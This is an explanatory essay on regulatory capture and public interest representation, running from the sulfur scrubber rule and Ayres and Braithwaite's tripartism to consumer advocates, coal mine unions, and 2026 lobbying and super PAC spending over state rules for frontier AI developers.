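Sometimes this does the public little harm. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how environmentalists and carmakers both supported a rule to cut sulfur in gasoline. A report had found that cleaner fuel would reduce harmful emissions more than redesigning engines would. Environmentalists got cleaner air, carmakers avoided a costly change to their products, and oil refiners paid for the new fuel. The evidence was strong enough that the refiners had trouble arguing against the rule.

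Such an alliance does not guarantee success either. In 1999 telephone companies began a campaign against a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills. They paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican American groups because, as one coalition member put it, "you have to put a human face on this". According to Leech and colleagues, the House passed the repeal with only two votes against, and no organized group opposed it. The Senate never found time for it, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone. Because the recruited groups believed in the cause, unlike some groups that receive corporate gifts, it is hard for outsiders to tell who was using whom.

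The best-known costly case is the fight over scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur dioxide from a power plant's smoke. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler told its history in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). A 1971 rule allowed new coal plants to emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide for each million British thermal units of heat in the coal they burned. Plants could meet the limit by installing a scrubber or by buying low-sulfur coal, much of which came from the West. The second option threatened mines in the East and Midwest, where much of the coal is high in sulfur.

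In 1977 Congress required new coal-fired power plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur, whatever coal they burned. Mine owners and the miners' union in regions that mined high-sulfur coal wanted this to protect their market. Environmentalists wanted it because they thought every new plant should use the best available technology, and because it would keep the West's air clean. The regulator's 1979 rule required plants to remove 70 to 90 percent, depending on the coal. The table shows how both rules apply to two typical kinds of coal.

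| | High-sulfur coal | Low-sulfur coal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions without a scrubber | 6.0 pounds | 1.0 pound |
| Removal needed under the 1971 rule | 80% | None |
| Removal needed under the 1979 rule | 90% | 70% |
| Emissions under the 1979 rule | 0.6 pounds | 0.3 pounds |

The environmentalists gained, since a new plant of either kind would be much cleaner than the old rule required. The high-sulfur mines gained more from the rule's design than from its strictness, because a utility that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for shipping coal from the West. A flat limit of 0.6 pounds would have been just as strict for the high-sulfur plant, but it would have preserved some of low-sulfur coal's advantage by letting the low-sulfur plant remove 40 percent instead of 70.

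The rule also applied only to new plants. By making them more expensive, it gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty ones running. Ackerman and Hassler argued that the law would cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could leave the air dirtier in some heavily populated regions. In 1990 Congress instead capped total sulfur dioxide from power plants and let the plants trade permits. Many older plants then cut emissions by switching to low-sulfur coal.

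Firms that profit from a rule, or stop opposing it, do not necessarily support it. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to a cotton dust rule once they had paid to comply with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American rule, or broad public support could also explain why the firms stopped. In the scrubber case, the winners lobbied for the specific feature that helped them, which is much stronger evidence of support than profit alone.

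### Which predictions hold up

The evidence fits well with Becker's claim that pressure provokes opposing pressure, since rich sides usually face rich opponents. None of the statistical studies tests his claim that wasteful policies meet more resistance, because none measures a policy's costs and benefits for everyone affected. The scrubber rule is evidence against a strong version of that claim. A cheaper way to cut sulfur was available, but the more expensive one won, partly because the environmentalists who might have opposed the waste supported the more expensive option.

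Olson was right that diffuse interests have less to spend. In the sample of 98 issues, the average citizen group reported $178,000 in lobbying expenses and the average company more than $1 million. But citizen groups made up about a quarter of the major organizations involved. Business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations on 16 issues and won only nine. It won nine of the 11 issues on which it faced labor. These numbers are small, but they count against the popular belief that diffuse interests nearly always lose. They don't show what happens when nobody organizes on the public's behalf, because the sample includes such an issue only if the other side is lobbying on it.

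These studies cannot test the menu auction or Laffont and Tirole's model, because their data include neither the offers groups made for rejected policies nor the findings agencies withheld. The results for agency comments would look the same whether business had supplied good information, selected the facts that suited it, or rewarded officials who listened.

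## Tripartism and the record of outside representatives

An outsider who could read the agency's files and sit in on its dealings with a firm would often know which of these had happened. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose giving a public interest group this access and the power to act on what it learns. They call the arrangement tripartism, because it adds a third party to the regulator and the firm. The book expands a 1991 article, *Tripartism*.

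### Why cooperation and collusion grow together

An inspector who enforces every rule may force a factory to install an expensive scrubber when a change in its production process would remove more sulfur for less money. Both sides can do better if the firm works toward the goal of the law and the inspector overlooks technical violations. They have to trust each other, which usually takes repeated dealings and some freedom to bend the rules.

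Unfortunately, corruption needs the same conditions. Grabosky and Braithwaite studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and hired many inspectors from the industry. These conditions favor cooperation, but a believer in capture would look for them too. An inspector who returns every month can collect regular bribes, and the inspector and the company have time to learn whether they can trust each other to keep quiet. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to police corruption, which is more common in squads that deal regularly with illegal gambling and prostitution than among officers who investigate burglaries.

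Agencies usually make collusion between inspectors and firms harder by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, but both precautions also prevent useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the long relationships and wide discretion, and have outside representatives watch for collusion.

Their public interest group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. Without the last power, the other two could achieve little, since a firm can ignore a group that has no way to act after the negotiations.

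Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected safety representative walks around the factory with the inspector, asks questions at the closing meeting and receives the report and later letters. If the inspector finds a dangerous machine and does nothing, the representative can start the enforcement action instead. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction when the book appeared.

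In the basic version of tripartism, the government or a council of public interest groups chooses one group for each law, and that group elects its negotiator. The group does not need to be selfless. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could defend a law on the quality of cars, and that flour millers might be the best opponents of a cozy deal that keeps wheat expensive. They designed the arrangement for enforcing existing rules, and writing new ones would require more groups to take part.

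### The game between regulator and firm

Ayres and Braithwaite build on an example from the political scientist John Scholz. An agency can be flexible or enforce every rule, and a firm can work toward cleaner air or evade its obligations. The table shows the sulfur removed each year and what the firm pays.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative firm | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
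| Evasive firm | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If they meet only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at a cost of $2 million.

Repeated dealings can solve this problem. Suppose the agency starts flexible and then copies what the firm did the year before, a strategy known as tit for tat. A firm that evades for one year and then cooperates again saves $1 million in the first year. In the second, it faces a strict agency and pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion is not worthwhile as long as the firm values a dollar next year at more than 50 cents today, after allowing for the chance that the relationship ends. The same threshold applies if the firm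 keeps evading. Rotating inspectors weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a firm has less reason to protect its reputation with someone who is about to leave.

### Why some capture may be good

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. In this game, an uncaptured agency considers only sulfur, while a captured one gives a weight *α* to the firm's costs and 1 − *α* to sulfur. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish three kinds of capture by their effect on the outcome. To value each effect, suppose that removing a ton of sulfur is worth $40,000 to the public, so 25 tons are worth $1 million.

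| Form of capture | Before | After | Change in total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inefficient | Both cooperate | The firm evades and the agency tolerates it | −$1 million |
| Zero-sum | Both are hostile | The firm evades and the agency tolerates it | +$1 million |
| Efficient | Both are hostile | Both cooperate | +$2 million |

"Zero-sum" is a misleading name, because the total can go up or down. In the example, the firm saves $2 million and the public loses 25 tons, so the change is harmful if a ton is worth more than $80,000. Ayres and Braithwaite expect this kind of change to be harmful in many cases, including pollution, and they also object that it rewards firms that cheat over firms that obey the law.

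They welcome efficient capture. An agency that considers only sulfur reductions will impose an extra $2 million of costs on a cooperative firm to remove another 25 tons. The firm expects this, so it doesn't cooperate. If the agency gives some weight to the firm's costs, it is no longer tempted to do this, and the firm can safely cooperate. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition this isn't capture, because the industry has not turned regulation away from the public interest. A later model, in *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017), reaches a related conclusion. A politician who appoints a regulator generally prefers one whom an interest group can win over by improving quality to one who is immune to capture. The preferred regulator starts out more opposed to the group than the politician is.

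The difficulty is that sympathy for cooperative firms may extend to evasive ones. Take the values above, in millions of dollars. If the firm evades, the captured agency prefers to tolerate it when

2(1 − *α*) − *α* > 3(1 − *α*) − 3*α*,

which means that *α* is greater than one third. If the firm cooperates, the agency prefers to be flexible when

4(1 − *α*) − 2*α* > 5(1 − *α*) − 4*α*,

which also means that *α* is greater than one third. An agency that is sympathetic enough to treat a good firm well will therefore let a bad one get away with it, so the firm evades. The two thresholds coincide in Scholz's example whatever a ton of sulfur is worth. Other payoffs can separate them, but lobbying alone cannot be relied on to produce the good kind of capture.

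Ayres and Braithwaite propose changing what regulators think of one another. Suppose an inspector's colleagues despise anyone who goes easy on cheats, and the inspector minds this as much as losing $500,000. The agency then tolerates evasion only if *α* is above one half. If *α* is between one third and one half, the agency cooperates with firms that cooperate and punishes those that don't. A firm might still lobby to raise *α* above one half, but it would gain only another $1 million a year.

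### A group that can punish

If a public interest group also has the power to enforce the rules, it can take an evasive firm to court when the agency tolerates the evasion. The firm then has to win over both the agency and the group. If there are several such groups, any one of them can sue, even if the firm has won over the agency and all the others.

Suppose it costs $600,000 a year to make the agency tolerate evasion, and the same for each group. A firm that starts from mutual cooperation gains $1 million by evading, so capturing the agency alone is worthwhile, but capturing the agency and one group, at $1.2 million, is not. A firm that starts from mutual hostility gains $2 million, so three groups are needed to deter it. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists cannot be bought. If one of them belongs to a group with the power to sue, the firm wastes whatever it spends on the others.

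The group may rarely have to sue. The regulator can penalize the firm and stay on good terms with it, since everyone knows that the group would otherwise go to court. The group can also embarrass a regulator who does nothing.

But the same power lets the group attack a cooperative firm for the sake of another 25 tons. Ayres and Braithwaite want disapproval to restrain the group as it restrains regulators, but they admit there is less reason for optimism about the group. Studies show that most regulators prefer persuasion to punishment, but there is no similar body of evidence for activists.

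### Who watches the group?

Ayres and Braithwaite rely on potential competition to keep the public interest group in check, because a second watchdog would also need watching. They borrow the idea of a contestable market, in which even a monopolist keeps prices low because a high price would attract a competitor. A group's leaders should likewise stay honest if they know that others are ready to replace them. For this to work, all the members must be able to see the deals their leaders make. Dissatisfied members can then vote the leaders out, or leave and form a group that asks for the seat.

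Braithwaite had seen something like this when he headed the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote Australian product standards. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might turn up later. Few members read their representatives' reports, but former representatives did, and the federation occasionally replaced a representative.

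*Tripartism* acknowledges a weakness in the analogy in a footnote. Few real markets are contestable, and several studies of American airline routes, once a favorite example, rejected the theory. Ross Cheit, who studied how public and private bodies set safety standards, looked at who actually takes part in such decisions rather than who could in theory. A rival group has to notice that the incumbent has sold out, pay to organize, and persuade whoever awards the seat. If the regulator awards it, a docile group may keep the seat for years.

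The article mentions two other ways to choose which groups get seats. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers suggested that political parties say in their election platforms which groups they would include and on what terms. Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen a publicly funded voucher to assign to a group, and the groups with the most vouchers could get the seats. The vouchers would also fund the groups, but citizens would have little reason to find out which group deserved theirs.

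### Critics and replies

*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, published in *Critical Review* in 1993, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their reforms are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. This criticism has some force because the game assumes that a firm must pay separately for each group it wins over. If regulators and activists rely on the same experts or have the same funders, one payment may influence them all. The corporate grants to nonprofits that Bertrand and colleagues traced suggest that some groups' support may also be inexpensive.

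The book discusses influence that nobody pays for. People may absorb the view that what is good for General Motors is good for America, and regulators may go easy on firms because fighting is unpleasant. Tripartism is a good answer to regulators' avoidance of conflict, since a regulator who appeases the firm now has to fight the group. It helps less with the absorbed view, because the group's members may hold it too.

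The group may also be too aggressive. Leaders who raise money or win elections by denouncing business may prefer losing a public fight to settling quietly. In a 1991 study of workplace safety in 34 American states, Scholz found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. Filing a complaint is also very different from taking part in negotiations. In their view, groups become zealots because regulators exclude them. A group that rarely gets a hearing tries to win all it can at once, but it could compromise if it expected to negotiate again soon.

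They support this with a version of the sulfur game in which the group does not know whether the firm is cooperating. If *p* is the probability that it is, punishing the firm removes an expected 125*p* + 75(1 − *p*) tons, and restraint removes 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*). Punishing removes 25 more tons for any value of *p*, so an uninformed group always punishes. But an informed group would also gain 25 tons by punishing if it met the firm only once. Information helps because it allows the group to play tit for tat, which it has reason to do only if it expects to deal with the firm again. A permanent seat may therefore do more to restrain a zealous group than access to files would.

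In *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*, the legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld tests such hopes against American experience with three much-praised federal mechanisms: rules that agencies negotiate with interested parties, lawsuits in which citizens seek penalties for violations, and Project XL, an Environmental Protection Agency experiment. He concludes that none produced true collaboration, which he says requires that the parties seek consensus instead of an advantage in some larger fight, and that every significantly affected interest has a representative.

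Seidenfeld would still allow experiments at individual facilities. He thinks collaboration can work if the issue is local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and their representatives answer to the people they speak for. He also thinks the mainstream beneficiaries must be able to exclude fringe groups that want the process to fail. This last condition is hard to combine with contestability, because a group with that power could also exclude rivals who accuse it of selling out.

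On other points the two sides are closer than they may seem. Ayres and Braithwaite limited the basic version to enforcement, and they wrote that putting their theory into practice would first require detailed research on the industry. Seidenfeld's objections apply more strongly to a national rule with dozens of affected interests than to one factory and its workers. But Braithwaite still maintains, in *Responsive regulation* on his website, that money will capture and corrupt regulation without a third party.

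A group may also demand more than the public wants. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that its demands mostly offset the firm's. Suppose the law requires a factory to remove 100 tons of sulfur, and the firm argues for 80 and settles with the agency at 90. If an equally powerful group joins the negotiations and asks for 120, and the settlement falls midway between the group and the firm, the result is 100. The group would have to ask for more than 140 to leave the outcome further from the law than before. This is reassuring if the law is a good one, but if the legislature set the standard too high, the firm's lobbying was improving the outcome and the group undoes that improvement.

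Finally, the group has to exist. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that it usually will, because a law that hurts business seldom passes unless some group has pushed for it. They concede that corporate taxes may be an exception. A stronger objection is that public anger may last only long enough to pass a law, which then has to be enforced for decades, and free-riding gets worse as the anger fades. Ayres and Braithwaite propose public money for the group's staff and technical advisers. They also point out that it doesn't take many volunteers. Most workers will never read an inspection report on a notice board, but one or two might read it and complain. The Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors.

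The limited evidence they had suggested that weakness was a bigger problem than zealotry. Joseph Rees (1988) studied an American program in which committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection at their own job sites. The program's designers estimated that enforcing the official rules could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of the injuries that kept people off work. The committees could also deal with hazards the rules didn't cover, and they usually agreed on what to do within minutes. When they disagreed, managers insisted that the workers prove a rule required the change, some managers simply announced a decision, and the workers often gave in.

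### Public advocates for electricity customers

The best statistical evidence comes from a related arrangement, in which a government office represents the diffuse interest. *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014), by the insurance scholar Daniel Schwarcz, calls this proxy advocacy and distinguishes it from tripartite programs, which help private groups take part. A public office avoids free-riding because it has a budget and does not need members. But no rival group can replace it, and its independence depends on the politicians who appoint its head and approve its budget.

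In the United States, state commissions set the prices that many electric companies charge. A commission decides how much profit a company may earn on its shareholders' investment, called the allowed return on equity. It also decides how to divide the company's costs among households, shops and factories.

Rising fuel costs made these decisions controversial in the 1970s. By 1980 electric companies were asking for increases of about $11 billion, more than ten times as much as in 1970. Consumer groups that wanted to object first had to persuade the commission to admit them, which used up money they needed for the hearing. Between 1970 and 1995, 31 states responded by creating consumer advocates with a right to take part in hearings (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006, *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*).

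The advocate receives the evidence the company files, presents its own witnesses, and can appeal the decision to a court, but it does not vote on the decision. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 employees and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) measured what these offices achieved. They collected all 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric companies from 1980 to 2007 and compared states with and without an advocate, adjusting for fuel costs, interest rates, state politics and lasting differences between states.

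| Outcome | Average | Estimated difference with an advocate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed return on equity | 13.5% | 0.45 percentage points lower |
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 28% | 14 percentage points lower |
| Household price divided by business price | 1.38 | 0.12 lower |

The lower return cost the average company $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of its operating income. That is several times the budget of a typical advocate's office, and many states have more than one company. Spread over all customers, the savings came to about $6.12 a year per household.

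Companies usually ask for a review when they want to raise prices, so Fremeth and colleagues take the drop in reviews as a sign that companies put off requests they expected to lose. The effect on returns is also harder to measure because the commission hears only the cases that companies choose to bring. The estimated reduction in returns was 0.45 points with a correction for this and 0.33 without it.

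Households gained much more, about $42 a year, from the way commissions divided the costs. But businesses paid for that gain, and the estimate depends on only three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007. If the estimate is right, consumer advocates mainly move money from some consumers to others. Most advocates have a duty to represent every kind of customer, but Fremeth and colleagues had predicted that they would favor households, because elected politicians appoint them and households vote.

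A 2006 case in Illinois shows how an advocate can affect a decision. Commonwealth Edison, the electric company that serves Chicago, asked for a return of 11 percent. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission did not accept his figure, but it praised his method and allowed 10.045 percent, less than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

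### Did the advocates cause the difference?

Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic state governments were more likely to create advocates when they were unsure of re-election, apparently to protect consumers from their successors. The pattern was especially strong for offices that represented only households, which are poorly organized, and did not appear for offices that represented industrial customers. States therefore did not create advocates at random, and a state that had turned against its electric companies might create an advocate and appoint tougher commissioners at about the same time.

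Comparing each state before and after it gained an advocate controls for lasting differences between states, but not for a change of mood like this one. Sixteen of the 33 advocates in the study existed before the data begin, so the comparison depends on the other 17.

Fremeth and colleagues tried to solve the problem by using the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints about government. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have a consumer advocate, and ombudsmen take no part in rate reviews. The estimate based on this link was larger, 0.83 points. It is not very convincing, because states may have both offices when voters want government to stand up for ordinary people, and those voters could also influence the commission directly.

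An earlier study by Holburn and Spiller, *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, also found that companies postponed reviews and received lower returns in states with advocates. Holburn and Vanden Bergh report its estimate for the 1980s as 0.19 to 0.37 points. They also cite Glenn Woroch's finding that commissions kept more of the cost of nuclear plants out of customers' rates when advocates were heavily involved. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but its size still seems uncertain.

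A lower return also does not prove that the public is better off. Advocates corrected a mistake if commissions had been too generous, but otherwise they may have discouraged investment that customers would later need. The estimates of returns and prices cannot show which of these happened.

Ontario gives some idea of what happens without a public office. According to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016), organizations of large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation at the province's energy regulator. These customers had enough at stake to pay for representation, as Olson would expect, but their interests differ from those of households when the regulator divides costs between them.

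### Consumer representatives in insurance

Both public offices and private groups represent consumers in insurance regulation. Texas has a state office that represents policyholders on rates and rules. California relies more on private groups. Under a law that voters approved in 1988, a consumer group can challenge an insurer's proposed rates, and if the group makes a substantial contribution to the decision, the insurer must pay the group's reasonable costs. The national association of state insurance regulators pays for some consumer representatives to attend its meetings.

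Schwarcz treats such programs as a remedy for more than bribery. A regulator who hears only from insurers may come to share their outlook, or may be overwhelmed by technical material that nobody else has time to check. A representative who reads this material on behalf of policyholders can help with both problems, even if every official is honest.

California's method of payment resembles the rewards in Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates, since a group earns nothing if it has no effect. This encourages serious work, but a group needs enough money to wait for its fees and has little reason to spend time on a filing it expects to find acceptable.

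Results are harder to measure in insurance than in electricity, where a commission sets a single allowed return for each company, which researchers can compare before and after. Insurance representatives also argue about the wording of policies and the handling of claims, and a better clause may not show up in any price. Access to data is also a problem, because a representative without it can only ask the company or the regulator what is going on. Schwarcz argues in *Transparently Opaque* that the lack of transparency in insurance markets reflects a pervasive flaw in state regulation. Transparency matters partly because it helps hold regulators to account, and he proposes extending the powers of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to insurance.

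### Unions and injuries in coal mines

Coal mining comes closer to tripartism as Ayres and Braithwaite describe it. Since 1977 American law has let miners choose a representative who can accompany government inspectors and demand an inspection when a mine seems dangerous. In a union mine, the union normally fills this role.

In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), the legal scholar Alison Morantz compared union and nonunion underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. After adjusting for mine size and other differences, she found that union mines had about a seventh to a third fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations. The estimated reduction in deaths was larger but much less precise, because deaths are rare. Earlier research had found no such benefit in the 1970s and 1980s.

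Union mines reported more injuries in total. Morantz suspects that this reflects better reporting, since a nonunion miner may not report a sprained back but would find it hard to hide an amputation. A study based only on total reported injuries would have suggested that unions made mines more dangerous.

Nonunion miners have the same legal right to a representative, so the law alone cannot explain the difference between union and nonunion mines. A union can train its representative and support a miner who angers the boss. It also bargains over working conditions directly, without the regulator. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of tripartism, and union mines may differ from other mines in ways that Morantz could not measure. It does suggest that people benefit more from a legal right when an organization supports them.

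### What effective representatives have

Steady funding seems close to essential. State utility advocates have it, and so do mining unions as long as they keep their members. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves say that tripartism will not work where the weaker party has neither power nor information. A legislature that funds an advocate can also threaten its budget, but Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate, and several had strengthened theirs.

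Money is useful mainly because it buys expertise. In the Illinois case, the Citizens Utility Board gave the commission another way to calculate the return, which the commission could use without accepting everything the board wanted. A general complaint about high bills would probably have achieved little.

Experts need data, and if they have the right to see a company's filings, they don't have to guess its costs. Some representatives have information of their own. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a nursing home that has promised to stop serving cold food. The residents can tell at every meal whether the home has kept its promise, but an inspector who visits once a year cannot.

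The right to sue makes an advocate's evidence harder to ignore. An American utility commission has to give reasons based on the record, and a court can overturn a decision that looks arbitrary, so the commission has a reason to answer a good argument on the record from an advocate who can appeal. Rees's safety committees had no such leverage on workplace issues beyond the official rules, and managers stopped listening to them on those issues.

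State advocates usually received funding, data and the right to appeal together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A researcher would need states that granted only some of these features or changed them one at a time. Some states have later amended their advocates' powers, so part of that comparison may be possible.

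## The contest over rules for frontier AI developers

Many states have a public office that represents electricity customers, but people affected by frontier AI have no such office. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American politicians are still deciding what rules these companies should follow and whether the states or Congress should write them, so most of the contest takes place in legislatures and elections.

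### Who wants what

Leading the Future, a super PAC, runs the best-funded campaign for light rules. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of its network's money to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Leading the Future wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would crush startups that cannot afford compliance lawyers, and that slowing American companies would help China catch up. The donors also have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*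 (Campaign Legal Center, 2026), so a law that lowered either company's value by 1 percent would cost its owners about $10 billion.

Anthropic also sells frontier models, yet it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter safety rules and funds three super PACs. Anthropic argues that powerful AI carries serious risks and that the companies building it have a duty to the public. Critics suspect a commercial motive. In 2025 David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would hurt startups. Both motives could be at work, as with the bootleggers and Baptists, because a safety rule that Anthropic already follows costs it less than it costs a rival.

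Safety advocates are the organizations and donors who press for stricter rules on frontier developers. The organizations include the Center for AI Safety, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Safety advocates argue that a developer keeps the profit from releasing a model early but would bear only a small part of the damage if the model helped someone build a biological weapon. The organizations depend on patrons such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and few are funded mainly by members' dues.

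Other groups want rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Unions worry that employers will use AI to replace or monitor workers. Child-safety groups want chatbot makers to be held responsible for conversations that encourage teenagers to harm themselves. Neighbors of proposed data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use.

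Public opinion leans the same way. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a CNN poll from September 2026 in which more than 75 percent had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and a Gallup poll in which seven in ten opposed data centers in their community. These polls don't measure how many people would change their vote or give money because of their views.

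### Counting the money

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table shows this spending for April to June 2026, with figures from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.99 million |
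| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Meta also lobbies on privacy, online child safety and energy, so its total overstates what it spends on AI rules. The AI companies started out spending much less. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026.

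Spending rose again over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 investigation by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The 23 percent increase implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. The two counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

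Many other industries lobby on AI. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on it at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. They represented hospitals, media companies, banks and weapons makers as well as software firms, so the total is a poor measure of how many wanted lighter rules for frontier developers.

Election money is harder to count because it passes from donors to committees and then to advertisers. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding these stages together, since that counts the same dollars more than once. In the table below, Koltai's figures cover the first two stages. The spending figures come from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election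 bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

| Stage | What the figure covers | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received | Leading the Future's network, from its main donors | $125 million |
| Received | Public First Action, from Anthropic | $40 million |
| Passed on | Leading the Future to its Democratic and Republican arms | $40 million |
| Passed on | Public First Action to its three super PACs | $24.3 million |
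| Spent | Both networks, primaries | $50.7 million |
| Spent | Both networks, general election to late October | $8.5 million |
| Spent | All AI super PACs, House and Senate races | $79 million |

The two networks spent a total of $59.2 million. Most of the difference between that and $79 million probably comes from smaller committees and from spending in the last days of the campaign. The $79 million figure also fits with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which counts $250 million from the two industries together, $170 million from crypto and the remaining $80 million from AI.

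Two higher donation totals are also easy to misread. Leading the Future announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure may include pledges and money raised by affiliates that don't report to the election regulator. The Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180 million includes Anthropic's donations, so it does not measure the campaign against regulation alone. All these spending figures leave out state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025.

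Many AI safety groups are charities, which American law bars from supporting candidates and allows to lobby only within limits. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. That is several times what any AI super PAC has raised, but as a charity the institute cannot spend it on supporting candidates.

Groups that can take part in elections have much less money. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, had nearly $400,000 in the bank in mid-2026, while a pro-industry super PAC had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's gifts make that an overstatement, but it is close to true for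 groups without a developer's backing.

### California's veto and second attempt

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 with support from Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

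OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Opponents argued that Congress should decide such questions, and that developers would stop releasing models for public download if courts could hold them liable for what other people did with those models. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including the removal of a planned state agency. After Wiener made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

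Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, when a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require them to undergo audits or hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it, technology trade groups opposed it, and Newsom signed it.

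SB 53 also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 does not fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. He may still have been consistent, since a crude threshold does less harm in a law that requires less of developers. Lobbying may also have mattered, but the public record does not show how much each factor contributed.

### New York's RAISE Act

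New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former software engineer, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill or have it rewritten. She signed it in December, after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
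| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
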